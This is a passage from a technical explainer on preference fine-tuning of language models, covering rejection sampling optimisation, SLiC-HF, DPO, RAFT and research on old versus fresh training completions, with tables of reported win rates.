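The probability of drawing a completion and then keeping it is π_ref · π_opt / (M · π_ref), which equals π_opt / M. Since M is the same for every completion, the kept completions follow the optimal policy's distribution.

The earlier example with completions A, B and C can serve as a check. Their scores were 0, 1 and 2, so at β = 1 their acceptance probabilities are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The supervised policy produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The products of these probabilities are 0.081, 0.110 and 0.100, so about 29% of all draws are accepted. Of the accepted draws, 28% are A, 38% are B and 34% are C, the same shares as under the optimal policy in the earlier table.

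### What β does to the sample

Suppose now that the supervised policy writes four completions equally often, with invented rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.

| Reward | Accepted at β = 0.5 | Share of kept draws | Accepted at β = 5 | Share of kept draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 66% | 1 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 24% | 0.90 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.82 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.67 | 20% |

At β = 0.5, two thirds of the kept draws are the best completion and almost none are the worst. At β = 5, the kept draws look much like the original ones. If β keeps growing, RSO eventually keeps every draw, and its sampling becomes the same as SLiC-HF's.

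At β = 0.05, by contrast, the second-best completion is accepted about once in 22,000 draws. As β approaches 0, only the highest-scoring completion is accepted. This limit is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples n completions and keeps the one with the top score. Much of the literature on language models, including Lambert's textbook, calls best-of-n "rejection sampling", although best-of-n is only an extreme case of the statistical method.

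Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of trust in the reward model. A small β suits an accurate reward model, while a larger β limits the damage from a bad one. In best-of-n, n plays a similar role. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that more candidates increase both the winner's score and the risk that it comes from an error in the reward model.

Liu and colleagues sampled 64 completions per prompt and kept eight. They set r_max to the highest score among the candidates, since the highest score among all possible texts is unknown. The program goes through the candidates, accepts each with the probability above, and removes the accepted ones from the pool. It then resets r_max to the highest remaining score and repeats the process until it has eight.

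Removing accepted candidates guarantees that the program finishes, because the best remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1. It also makes the result approximate, because no candidate can appear twice. If a developer kept two of the four completions in the example, the best could make up at most half of them, but the optimal policy requires 66%. The samples match the optimal policy exactly only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

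The eight remaining completions form four random pairs, and the ranking model labels each pair. RSO uses the size of the score only to decide which completions stay in the data.

Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit posts, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. This win rate was based on the ranking model's scores, so keeping only the candidates that model scored highest (β = 0) produced a worse policy even when measured by the same model.

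### Three sources of pairs

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues compare three policies trained on different pairs. The first, which they call direct, learned from the human pairs. The second, sft-sample-rank, learned from samples of the supervised policy that the ranking model had labelled, which is close to SLiC-HF's recipe. The third, rso-sample-rank, learned from samples that went through rejection sampling before the ranking model labelled them.

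They again used a T5-large policy and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, and ran the experiment on two tasks. One was the Reddit summaries, now with 93,000 human comparisons. The other was the helpfulness part of a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where the ranking model agreed with held-back human choices 69.75% of the time.

Three automatic judges compared each policy's answers with the reference text. One was the ranking model that had labelled the pairs. Another was a reward model built on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and trained on the same human comparisons. The third was the larger PaLM 2-L, which worked from a handful of example judgements in its prompt. It judged each pair of answers eight times, with their order reversed in half of the trials, and could declare a tie. These are the win rates with the logistic loss that DPO uses:

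| Task | Source of pairs | Ranking model | Second reward model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Human pairs | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| Summaries | Supervised samples, relabelled | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| Summaries | Accepted samples, relabelled | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |
| Dialogue | Human pairs | 51.63% | 36.13% | 24.01% |
| Dialogue | Supervised samples, relabelled | 85.09% | 58.65% | 39.56% |
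| Dialogue | Accepted samples, relabelled | 86.94% | 59.15% | 40.98% |

PaLM 2-L is the most independent of the three judges because it was not trained on the human comparisons. By its judgments, replacing human pairs with relabelled samples gained 1.3 points on summaries and 15.6 on dialogue. Rejection sampling then added 2.8 points on summaries and 1.4 on dialogue. Most of RSO's lead over DPO in dialogue therefore comes from using relabelled samples, which SLiC-HF already did.

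That first step changes the number of pairs as well as the completions and the labeller. Liu and colleagues sampled completions for prompts from the supervised training set, which for summaries has 117,000 posts. Four pairs per post would make about 468,000 pairs, five times the number that people labelled. Some of the benefit may come from this extra data, which a developer with a reward model can produce at will. The two arms that use samples had the same number of pairs per prompt, so quantity doesn't explain the effect of rejection sampling.

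For summaries, RSO's lead over direct training shrank from 4.1 points to 1.0 with a larger policy of 11 billion parameters. The PaLM 2-L win rates were 85.03% for human pairs, 85.66% for relabelled samples and 86.01% for RSO. In dialogue, RSO's lead held at the larger size, with win rates of 52.80% for human pairs, 66.79% for relabelled samples and 70.26% for RSO.

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer from Reddit posts to news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They assumed that the news articles had no reference summaries or comparisons available for training, so direct training could use only the Reddit pairs. For the other two arms, the policy generated summaries of the news articles and the ranking model labelled them. PaLM 2-L chose the policy's summary over the reference 37.36% of the time after direct training, 38.63% with relabelled samples and 39.71% with RSO. The gains are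 small, but they suggest that labelling samples with a ranking model lets a policy learn from prompts for which no person has compared answers, which direct training cannot do.

The ranking model is unreliable as the only means of evaluation, as results for the original SLiC hinge loss show. This loss ignores the supervised policy's probabilities. With human pairs on the summary task, it scored higher than the logistic loss when evaluated by the ranking model (86.92% against 84.35%), but much lower when evaluated by PaLM 2-L (60.54% against 67.72%). When Liu and colleagues divided by the supervised policy's probabilities inside the hinge, its results came close to those of the logistic loss.

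### Rejection sampling against a tournament

SLiC-HF's tournament also shifts the training pairs towards high-scoring completions. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues trained six policies on summaries with the logistic loss. "One round" means they paired the candidates only once.

| Candidates | Pairing | Ranking model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 supervised samples | One round | 88.63% | 68.51% |
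| 8 supervised samples | Tournament | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64 supervised samples | One round | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 supervised samples | Tournament | 91.14% | 71.08% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | One round | 92.37% | 71.86% |
| 8 accepted from 64 | Tournament | 93.35% | 71.69% |

Sampling more candidates helped little without a way of favouring the good ones. With 64 candidates, the tournament raised the win rate judged by PaLM 2-L by 2.2 points, to within 0.8 points of RSO. Adding a tournament after rejection sampling did not improve that win rate. The benefit seems to come from training on comparisons between good completions, and matching the optimal policy exactly may matter less than the theory suggests. However, RSO used only four pairs per prompt, whereas a tournament of 64 candidates produces 63.

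Differences of half a point are too small to interpret here. The first row appears to be the same policy as the one trained on relabelled supervised samples in the main experiment, since its ranking-model win rate is identical, but its PaLM 2-L score was 69.02% there and 68.51% here.

### What human raters chose

Liu and colleagues then hired 47 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The raters saw one answer from each of the three policies in random order, scored every answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best. Three people judged each example and the majority decided. For the policies trained with the logistic loss, the results were:

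| Source of pairs | Summaries: chosen | Summaries: quality | Dialogue: chosen | Dialogue: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| Supervised samples, relabelled | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Accepted samples, relabelled | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

Raters had no preference on the remaining examples. They chose RSO most often on both tasks, and more than twice as often as DPO. In dialogue, the raters and the automatic judges ranked the methods in the same order. On summaries, however, raters chose direct training twice as often as training on relabelled supervised samples, although all three automatic judges had ranked direct training last.

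The format of the vote could produce such a result. Raters named only their favourite of three, and two of the policies had learned from the same labeller and may have written similar summaries. For example, raters might judge 100 posts. On 55, they rank RSO first, relabelled samples second and direct training third. On 25, they rank direct training first and relabelled samples last. On the other 20, they rank relabelled samples first and direct training last. Direct training then gets 25 first places and relabelled samples get 20, although relabelled samples beat direct training on 75 posts.

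But the quality scores show the same pattern as the votes, even though a rater can give high marks to all three answers. Direct training scored 3.84 for quality, against 3.74. The normalised hinge loss gave almost the same pattern, with 21% against 11% of the choices and 3.80 against 3.68 for quality. Vote-splitting is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The automatic evidence for relabelled samples was also weaker than the agreement of three judges suggests. The ranking model had labelled the training pairs and selected the checkpoints, and the second reward model had been trained on the same comparisons. Only PaLM 2-L was independent, and it favoured relabelled samples by just 1.3 points. With the normalised hinge loss, even the second reward model gave nearly equal win rates (76.57% against 76.43%). The judges also compared each summary only with the reference, and two policies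 can beat it equally often even if one writes better summaries.

Length may also have played a part, though this is a guess. Direct training produced the longest summaries in SLiC-HF's experiments, and if that happened here too, raters might have rewarded the extra detail.

The quality gap of 0.1 is small, so the ratings are not strong evidence that relabelling harms summaries. They do weaken the claim that relabelling plain samples improves summaries. For summaries, the argument for using a reward model depends on RSO's extra step, which shifts the data towards better completions. For dialogue, human and automatic evaluations both showed that relabelled samples helped even without that step.

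### Training only on the best samples

A simpler way to use the reward model is to sample several answers, keep only those it scores highest, and fine-tune the policy to imitate them with the same loss as in supervised training. According to Lambert, this is among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, and it has no standard implementation. WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models both used it.

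RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and ReST (reinforced self-training), both from 2023, are named versions of the idea. Liu and colleagues ran one round of each as a baseline. For RAFT, they kept the top-scoring sample for each prompt. For ReST, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and kept every sample above 0.7. PaLM 2-L's win rates against the reference were as follows:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
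|---|---|---|
| ReST, one round | 34.36% | 15.58% |
| RAFT, one round | 53.77% | 24.99% |
| DPO on human pairs | 67.72% | 24.01% |
| RSO with logistic loss | 71.86% | 40.98% |

ReST's filter was too lenient to achieve much. RAFT matched direct training on dialogue but fell well behind it on summaries. Both methods can run for several rounds, with new samples from the improved policy each time, so testing them with a single round may understate how well they work. RSO also had only one round, so the comparison with it is fair.

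SLiC-HF's results better isolate the value of training on the losing completions. One policy imitated the best of eight samples and another trained on tournament pairs, both using the same number of samples from the same supervised policy, ranked by the same model. The first won 65.43% of comparisons with the reference, and the second won 86.21%. Imitating the best of eight can at most teach the policy to write on the first attempt what it could already produce in eight. A loss on pairs also lowers the probability of the losing completion, which can move the policy beyond anything in its own samples. The same freedom also lets the probability of the preferred completion fall.

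Newer work on mathematics gives imitation a better record. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, and sampled four answers per problem in each round. A program checked the final answers, so there was no learned reward model to make mistakes. They compared RAFT with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that measures each answer's reward against the average for the same prompt, and with DPO on fresh pairs in every round. The scores are average accuracies on three benchmarks:

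| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% |
| DPO, repeated with fresh pairs | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 52.3% |
| PPO | 52.5% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 56.3% |

RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO to RAFT. It reweights samples that an earlier version of the policy produced and limits the effect of extreme weights. With these changes, training only on correct answers worked almost as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, RAFT++ reached 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%. RAFT improved faster than GRPO during the first 100 to 200 iterations, but then its answers lost variety and GRPO overtook it.

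Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a reason to lower the probability of a whole solution, since much of it may be sound. That argument may not apply to summaries, where the ranking model compares two complete texts on overall quality. These results therefore qualify SLiC-HF's finding but don't overturn it. Losing completions are useful when the comparison is informative.

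The choice of which winning responses to keep can matter as much as the loss. *Aletheia* (2026) applied RAFT to models that check computer code. Training on every correct response gave a score of 51.20, while keeping at most five per prompt raised it to 67.20. Easy prompts yield more correct responses, so without a limit they dominate the training data. RAFT++ scored 60.41, lower than RAFT with the limit. The version of RAFT that Liu and colleagues ran keeps one completion per prompt, which avoids this imbalance.

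In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the poor samples and weighted each sample's contribution to the imitation loss by its reward. Simply multiplying the loss by the reward fails when rewards are negative, because the policy can lower the loss without limit by driving a bad answer's probability towards zero. They used a loss that removes this problem and reported consistently better results in mathematics than from imitating only the good samples.

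### Later tests of RSO

The SLiC-HF and RSO results come from T5 models, which are now several generations old. The largest had 11 billion parameters, and the supervised policies were weak enough that a ranking model ranked the reference summary above T5-large's more than half the time. A stronger supervised policy produces better samples, which could make relabelling more useful or leave it less room to help.

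Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, tested the components of many DPO variants on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. Their plain DPO baseline used reward-model labels. For every prompt, the model wrote five answers, a public reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. The evaluation was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate rose from 22.92% before training to 41.88% after three passes through these pairs. Sampling and relabelling therefore still works well on a much better model, although this experiment did not include a policy trained on human pairs for comparison.

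Rejection sampling raised that baseline's win rate by only 0.09 points, averaged over two judges, with and without the length correction. When the DPO loss divided each log-ratio by the completion's length, rejection sampling lowered the average by 0.93 points. The standard error of a single uncorrected win rate was about 1.5 points, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

A difference from the original method may explain part of this. Zhao, Winata and colleagues accepted completions by their rank among the candidates, which they found more stable than using the score, and then paired the best accepted completion with the worst. Filtering out poor candidates improves the loser in such a pair and so weakens the contrast. The original experiment paired completions at random, so filtering improved both completions without removing a deliberate contrast.

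*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a smaller test in an appendix, using a Mistral base model and Anthropic's dialogues. The test kept four of eight samples per prompt and compared RSO with the paper's own method, DoRA, under three losses. RSO had the lower win rate under two of them (54.0% against 58.5%, and 56.0% against 57.5%) and the higher one under the third (46.5% against 43.5%). However, the samples came from another model, Alpaca, whereas RSO was designed to use samples from the model that the policy starts from.

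Neither test included a human comparison of training on people's pairs with training on relabelled samples, so the reversal on summaries remains unexplained. Developers have moved towards repeated sampling. RSO takes all its samples before training begins, while iterative DPO, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, samples from the current policy, labels the new answers, updates the policy and repeats.

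## Whose completions the policy is trained on

The RSO experiments could not separate the effect of new completions from that of a new labeller. Three later papers come closer to doing so. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a large model in place of the human judge, so they could have any completion judged. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had the same model label old and fresh completions. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also kept the labeller fixed and varied how often the policy wrote new completions.

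In the table, "old" completions come from a dataset that existed before training, and "fresh" completions come from the policy being trained or from the supervised policy it started as.

| | Labels from people or a simulated human judge | Labels from a reward or ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Old completions | Direct training in the SLiC-HF and RSO experiments; offline arm of Tang and colleagues | Old-completion runs of Sun and colleagues |
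| Fresh completions | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it; one dataset test by Tang and colleagues | Relabelled samples in SLiC-HF and RSO; PPO; online arm of Tang and colleagues; fresh-completion runs of Sun and colleagues; summarisation runs of Kim and colleagues |

Comparing cells within a column shows the effect of changing the completions, and comparing cells within a row shows the effect of changing the labeller. The RSO comparison goes from the top left cell to the bottom right, so it changes both. The bottom left cell rarely uses real human judges, because collecting their judgements on every new batch is slow and expensive.

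### What the pairs leave open

A loss on pairs constrains the policy on the completions in those pairs, but users see whatever the policy generates. Coverage is how well the completions in the data represent those a policy might produce.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy produces only A and B, each half of the time. With β = 1, let the optimal policy give A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40. Another policy gives A 0.54, B 0.36 and C 0.10. A is 1.5 times as likely as B under both policies, so both have the same DPO loss on every pair that the reference can produce. But C has zero probability under the reference, so the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use a similar construction in *The Importance of Online Data* to prove that DPO can fail completely, even when its implicit rewards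 for A and B are nearly exact. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be large rather than infinite.

Training can still change the probability of completions that are not in the data, because completions share features. In another example from Song and colleagues, three answers start out equally likely, and B lies halfway between A and C in its features. Training on pairs in which B beats C moves the policy away from C's features and towards A's. One step could lower B's probability from 0.33 to 0.24 and C's to 0.09, while raising A's to 0.67. If quality depends on the same features, A is the best answer, and training has made it the most likely one. If quality depends on something else, raising A's probability may be a mistake, and the data contain no pair that would correct it.

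Song and colleagues define two levels of coverage for pairs sampled from the reference. Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every possible policy π and every completion,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

Local coverage bounds the ratio of a policy's probability for a completion to the reference's, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The ratio matters because a reward that is accurate on average over the data can be badly wrong on rare completions. If the reference produces a completion once in a million samples and the trained policy produces it every time, the average error is almost no guide to the error on that completion.

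With global coverage, DPO falls short of the best value of the objective by at most an amount of the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward over the reference's samples. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model needs only the smaller local constant, provided the scores stay between fixed limits −B and B. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference, which has no KL penalty. The trained policy's average score can be at most 2B higher than the reference's, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed 2B/β. These limits are realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise scores. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit of this kind. The guarantee for reinforcement learning can still be weak, since the local constant may be very large even when the divergence is modest.

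This analysis suggests that fresh completions could help without any labels. To test that, Song and colleagues built HyPO, which trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss and uses new samples from the policy only to estimate the KL penalty. They trained two models from the open Pythia family on Reddit summaries and averaged the results over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
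|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Part of the benefit of sampling therefore comes from applying a penalty to the policy's own completions. The penalty may not account for all of the benefit, since HyPO's win rates were still below those that earlier work reported for PPO in a similar setup.

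### Online and offline training with the same loss

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared training on pairs collected beforehand with training on pairs that the policy generates as it trains. They used four datasets of human preferences: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to use in place of human judges. They used it to relabel the original pairs and then to evaluate the policies.

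The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first used those pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size. Then, at every step, the current policy generated two completions for each prompt in the batch, the proxy labelled them, and the policy trained on these labelled pairs. Both arms used the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline arm but only one combination of these settings for the online arm.

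The online arm generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence from the supervised policy, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks. Its lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two tasks. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The two arms also used different labels, but the difference should have favoured offline training. The offline labels came from the model that later judged the policies, while the online labels came from a smaller model that imitated that judge. Better labels are therefore unlikely to explain the online arm's lead.

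Tang and colleagues tested the role of data variety more directly. They saved every pair from an online run, with its proxy label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training in the original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. When the pairs were shuffled, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. The shuffled run used the same labelled pairs as the online run but in a different order, so the policy often trained on completions it was unlikely to write at that point in training.

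Higher-quality completions didn't close the gap either. One dataset contained pairs sampled from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labeled by the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the supervised policy only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one completion came from the supervised policy. For example, pairing its completions with those from step 800 of online training worked better than pairing completions from steps 800 and 4,000, although both datasets contrast a weaker policy with a stronger one.

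The original pairs were also a strong baseline because Tang and colleagues had trained their supervised policy on both completions in every pair, so the old completions resembled the policy's own samples. Their offline arm therefore began close to on-policy and mainly lacked samples from later in training. In RSO's dialogue experiment, by contrast, the human-labeled pairs came from an unknown mixture of models, which may be why a single round of sampling helped so much.

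Two other explanations had limited support. When the policy only imitated the winner of each pair, online training still beat offline training on most tasks, but the shuffled data now worked about as well as online training. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, slowly narrowed the gap between online and offline training.

### Better at ordering pairs, worse at writing

Tang and colleagues found that policies that ordered preference pairs more accurately by implicit reward did not necessarily write better responses. On the original pairs, offline policies agreed with the golden model 60–70% of the time, while online policies agreed slightly less than half of the time. Yet the online policies' responses won more comparisons. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

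Likelihood displacement may explain this. The probability of the preferred completions in the original pairs fell in every arm, and most in the offline arm, so ranking those pairs more accurately only indirectly affects the text the policy generates.

In online training, the policy's completions change as it learns to favour the better ones, so it has little time to learn the ordering of any fixed set. But each update acts on completions that the policy is likely to produce. None of the policies, whether trained online or offline, ranked pairs of their own samples significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would rank them reliably, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

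These results come from T5 models and a simulated judge, and the test prompts came from the training data. They are strong evidence that the timing of samples can matter when the loss and the pairs stay the same, but they don't show how large the effect is for current chat models.

### How often to sample

Sampling schemes lie on a scale:

| Scheme | When the policy writes new completions | Example |
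|---|---|---|
| No sampling | Never | DPO on a public dataset |
| One-shot sampling | Once, before training | SLiC-HF and RSO |
| Batched resampling | After each round of training | Iterative DPO |
| Fully online training | Before every update | Online arm of Tang and colleagues |

Papers often use "online DPO" for both batched and fully online methods that use the DPO loss. The difference may not matter much if the batches are small enough. Tang and colleagues found that performance held steady when they shuffled the saved online data slightly, and dropped clearly only when they shuffled it more.

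Kim and colleagues track coverage from round to round to explain why repeated sampling can help. They analyse a version of iterative DPO that fits each new policy only to the latest batch of n pairs and always uses the supervised policy as the reference. Better data produce a policy closer to the optimum, which then generates better data for the next round.

Their main proof rests on these assumptions:

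- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the judge samples its labels from those preferences.
- The policy multiplies the supervised policy's probabilities by exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights θ.
- Some θ within a known distance R of the starting weights gives the optimal policy.
- Completions from the optimal policy vary along every feature direction, and coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the optimum.

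Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies. If the optimal policy's completions vary in formality but the sampled ones hardly do, the pairs contain little information about how to weight formality. Let C(e) be the worst coverage constant of any policy whose weights lie within distance e of the optimal ones. It is never more than exp(2e). If e_k bounds the distance after round k, the bound for the next round is

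e_{k+1}² = a · C(e_k) / n

where a collects the other terms, such as the number of features.

For example, suppose C(e) = exp(2e), the starting distance is 3 and a/n = 0.01. The bounds after each of five rounds are 2.01, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. Most of the improvement comes from better coverage, and the remaining error depends on the batch size. Drawing all five batches from the supervised policy would give a bound of 0.90 from the same number of pairs. With batches a third as large, the first bound would be 3.5, which is larger than the starting distance, so the proof would not guarantee any progress.

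Training on pairs from the supervised policy requires, in the worst case, on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs to bring the weights within ε of the optimum. Repeated sampling requires only the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε), ignoring some logarithmic factors and assuming β is about 1/R. For C(R) = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 pairs for the first method and about 3,900 for the second, though both figures omit constants that may be large. Repeated sampling still requires batches on the order of C(R) pairs or more, because the supervised policy has to produce some informative pairs before training can improve it.

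The benefit of fast convergence also depends on how accurate the preference labels are. If a reward model provides them, the policy converges to completions that model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested repeated DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. One set of runs drew new samples in each of five rounds, while another made five passes through the pairs from the first round. Both sets used the same labeller and started from the same samples. As judged by GPT-5 mini and averaged over five runs, results improved steadily with new samples. When training reused the first-round pairs, they levelled off early and worsened after the first pass.

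They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, with the reward model ArmoRM as the labeller. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.97% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.26% |
| Fresh pairs, one round | 39.83% |
| Fresh pairs, two rounds | 43.16% |
| Fresh pairs, three rounds | 45.44% |

Training for three rounds on fresh pairs gained 13.5 points, and three passes through fixed pairs gained 9.3. Resampling helped, but fixed pairs alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. The lead was smaller on the uncorrected win rate, where fresh pairs reached 43.54% and fixed pairs 41.18%.

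### When other models' completions work better

The quality of fresh samples is limited by the policy that generates them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined when sampling from the policy is worthwhile, using small problems with a few fixed choices, synthetic language tasks, and full-scale training on public preference data. It compared methods by whether they sample new completions and whether they lower the probability of poor ones. PPO does both, DPO on a fixed dataset only lowers the probability of poor completions, and repeated imitation of the best samples only uses new completions. Each feature generally improved on imitating the preferred completions in a fixed dataset, and combining them brought further gains.

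Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling completions from the policy during training helped more when the reference policy rarely wrote the best ones, because the policy could move towards them in steps, each time from a better starting point. If the reference policy already wrote them often, imitation from a fixed dataset could be enough.

This works only if some of the policy's early samples are good enough to learn from. Sun and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on each of five models of different strength. In each round, the model trained either on old completions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many models, or on fresh ones it had just written. PairRM, a public pairwise ranking model, labelled both kinds. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. "Old, fresh" means a round on old completions followed by a round on fresh ones.

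| Model | Start | Old | Fresh | Old, old | Old, fresh | Fresh, old | Fresh, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

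Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively as a chat model, gained more from fresh completions than from old ones in every comparison. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best when trained on old completions first and fresh ones afterwards. It scored 14 points lower after two rounds on its own completions.

For the other three models, old completions scored higher in all nine comparisons, but the differences were small. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points if each answer counts as either a win or a loss, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The evidence for using old completions comes mainly from Zephyr.

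Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely writes good answers and needs varied examples to learn what the labeller prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it gains more from high-quality completions.

Training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct tested whether variety and quality mattered in themselves. These completions were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were still off-policy for Zephyr. When training started from the supervised policy, the Llama pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own completions. Quality therefore mattered more in the second round, but Zephyr's own completions still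 worked best.

Length may also explain the first round's result. The supervised Zephyr wrote unusually short answers, averaging 824 in the benchmark's count, and a round of training on old completions raised this to 1,903. If all of its own samples were short, it could learn little from pairs of them about the value of a fuller answer. The length correction reduces the direct reward for writing more, but it doesn't remove the benefit of useful detail.

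The theory of Kim and colleagues allows for results like these because its limit on offline training depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the completions. If other models' answers represent the optimal policy better than the supervised policy's own answers do, old completions can be a more informative starting point. They also prove that training on a mixture of fresh completions and a carefully chosen fixed set can converge in two rounds, though computing their ideal set would be impractical for free-form text.

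Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing between old and fresh completions before training. For each prompt, the labeller compares two fresh completions with two old ones, which gives four comparisons. If the fresh completions win more than half of all comparisons, the developer should train on them. They won 62% for Llama-3, 40% for the supervised Zephyr and 66% for Zephyr after a round of training on old completions. These results matched which completions worked best in training. For Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, the fresh completions won less than half at every point.

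The result depends on the policy, the old dataset and the labeller, so the same model could be in either "stage" with different data. The test also failed once. After Zephyr had trained on its own completions, the new completions won 58% of comparisons, but the old ones gave the better second round, by 22.2% to 19.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the new completions, which was slightly lower than that of the old ones after correcting for length.

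Most of the pattern held when the SLiC-HF loss replaced the DPO loss. But Llama-3's win rate fell to 12.7%, half its starting value, after one round of training on old completions and a second on fresh ones. With DPO, the same sequence had raised it to 40.6%.

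## What a continuous score adds to a binary preference

In most of the experiments on old and fresh completions, each pair had a binary label from a person or a model. A reward model also estimates how much better one completion is than the other. Because the judges only picked winners, the reward model has to learn the size of this difference from how often they disagreed across similar pairs.

### How binary labels produce a graded score

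Suppose a dataset contains 200 pairs in which both summaries are accurate but one is slightly shorter, and another 200 in which one summary gets a fact wrong. Each pair is about a different post and has one label. The judges choose the shorter summary in 110 of the first 200 pairs and the accurate one in 190 of the second 200. A reward model that responds to length and accuracy minimizes its loss by scoring the shorter summary log(110/90) = 0.20 higher and the accurate one log(190/10) = 2.94 higher.

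A reward gap is an estimated preference probability expressed in log-odds. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.55, and a gap of 3 to 0.95. The estimate depends on which pairs the reward model treats as similar. If it groups pairs by length when the judges chose by accuracy, the gaps can be the wrong size even where the ranking is correct.

Binary labels also measure large gaps poorly. With 200 labels in each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.14 for the gap of 0.20 and 0.32 for the gap of 2.94. At a gap of 8, judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse completion about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a few hundred similar pairs are too few to distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 10.

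A policy trained with DPO is also one network fitted to all the pairs, so it too can average over similar pairs. But a reward model's scores exist before the policy starts training, so a developer can use them to give each pair its own target.

### A narrow win and a clear win under different losses

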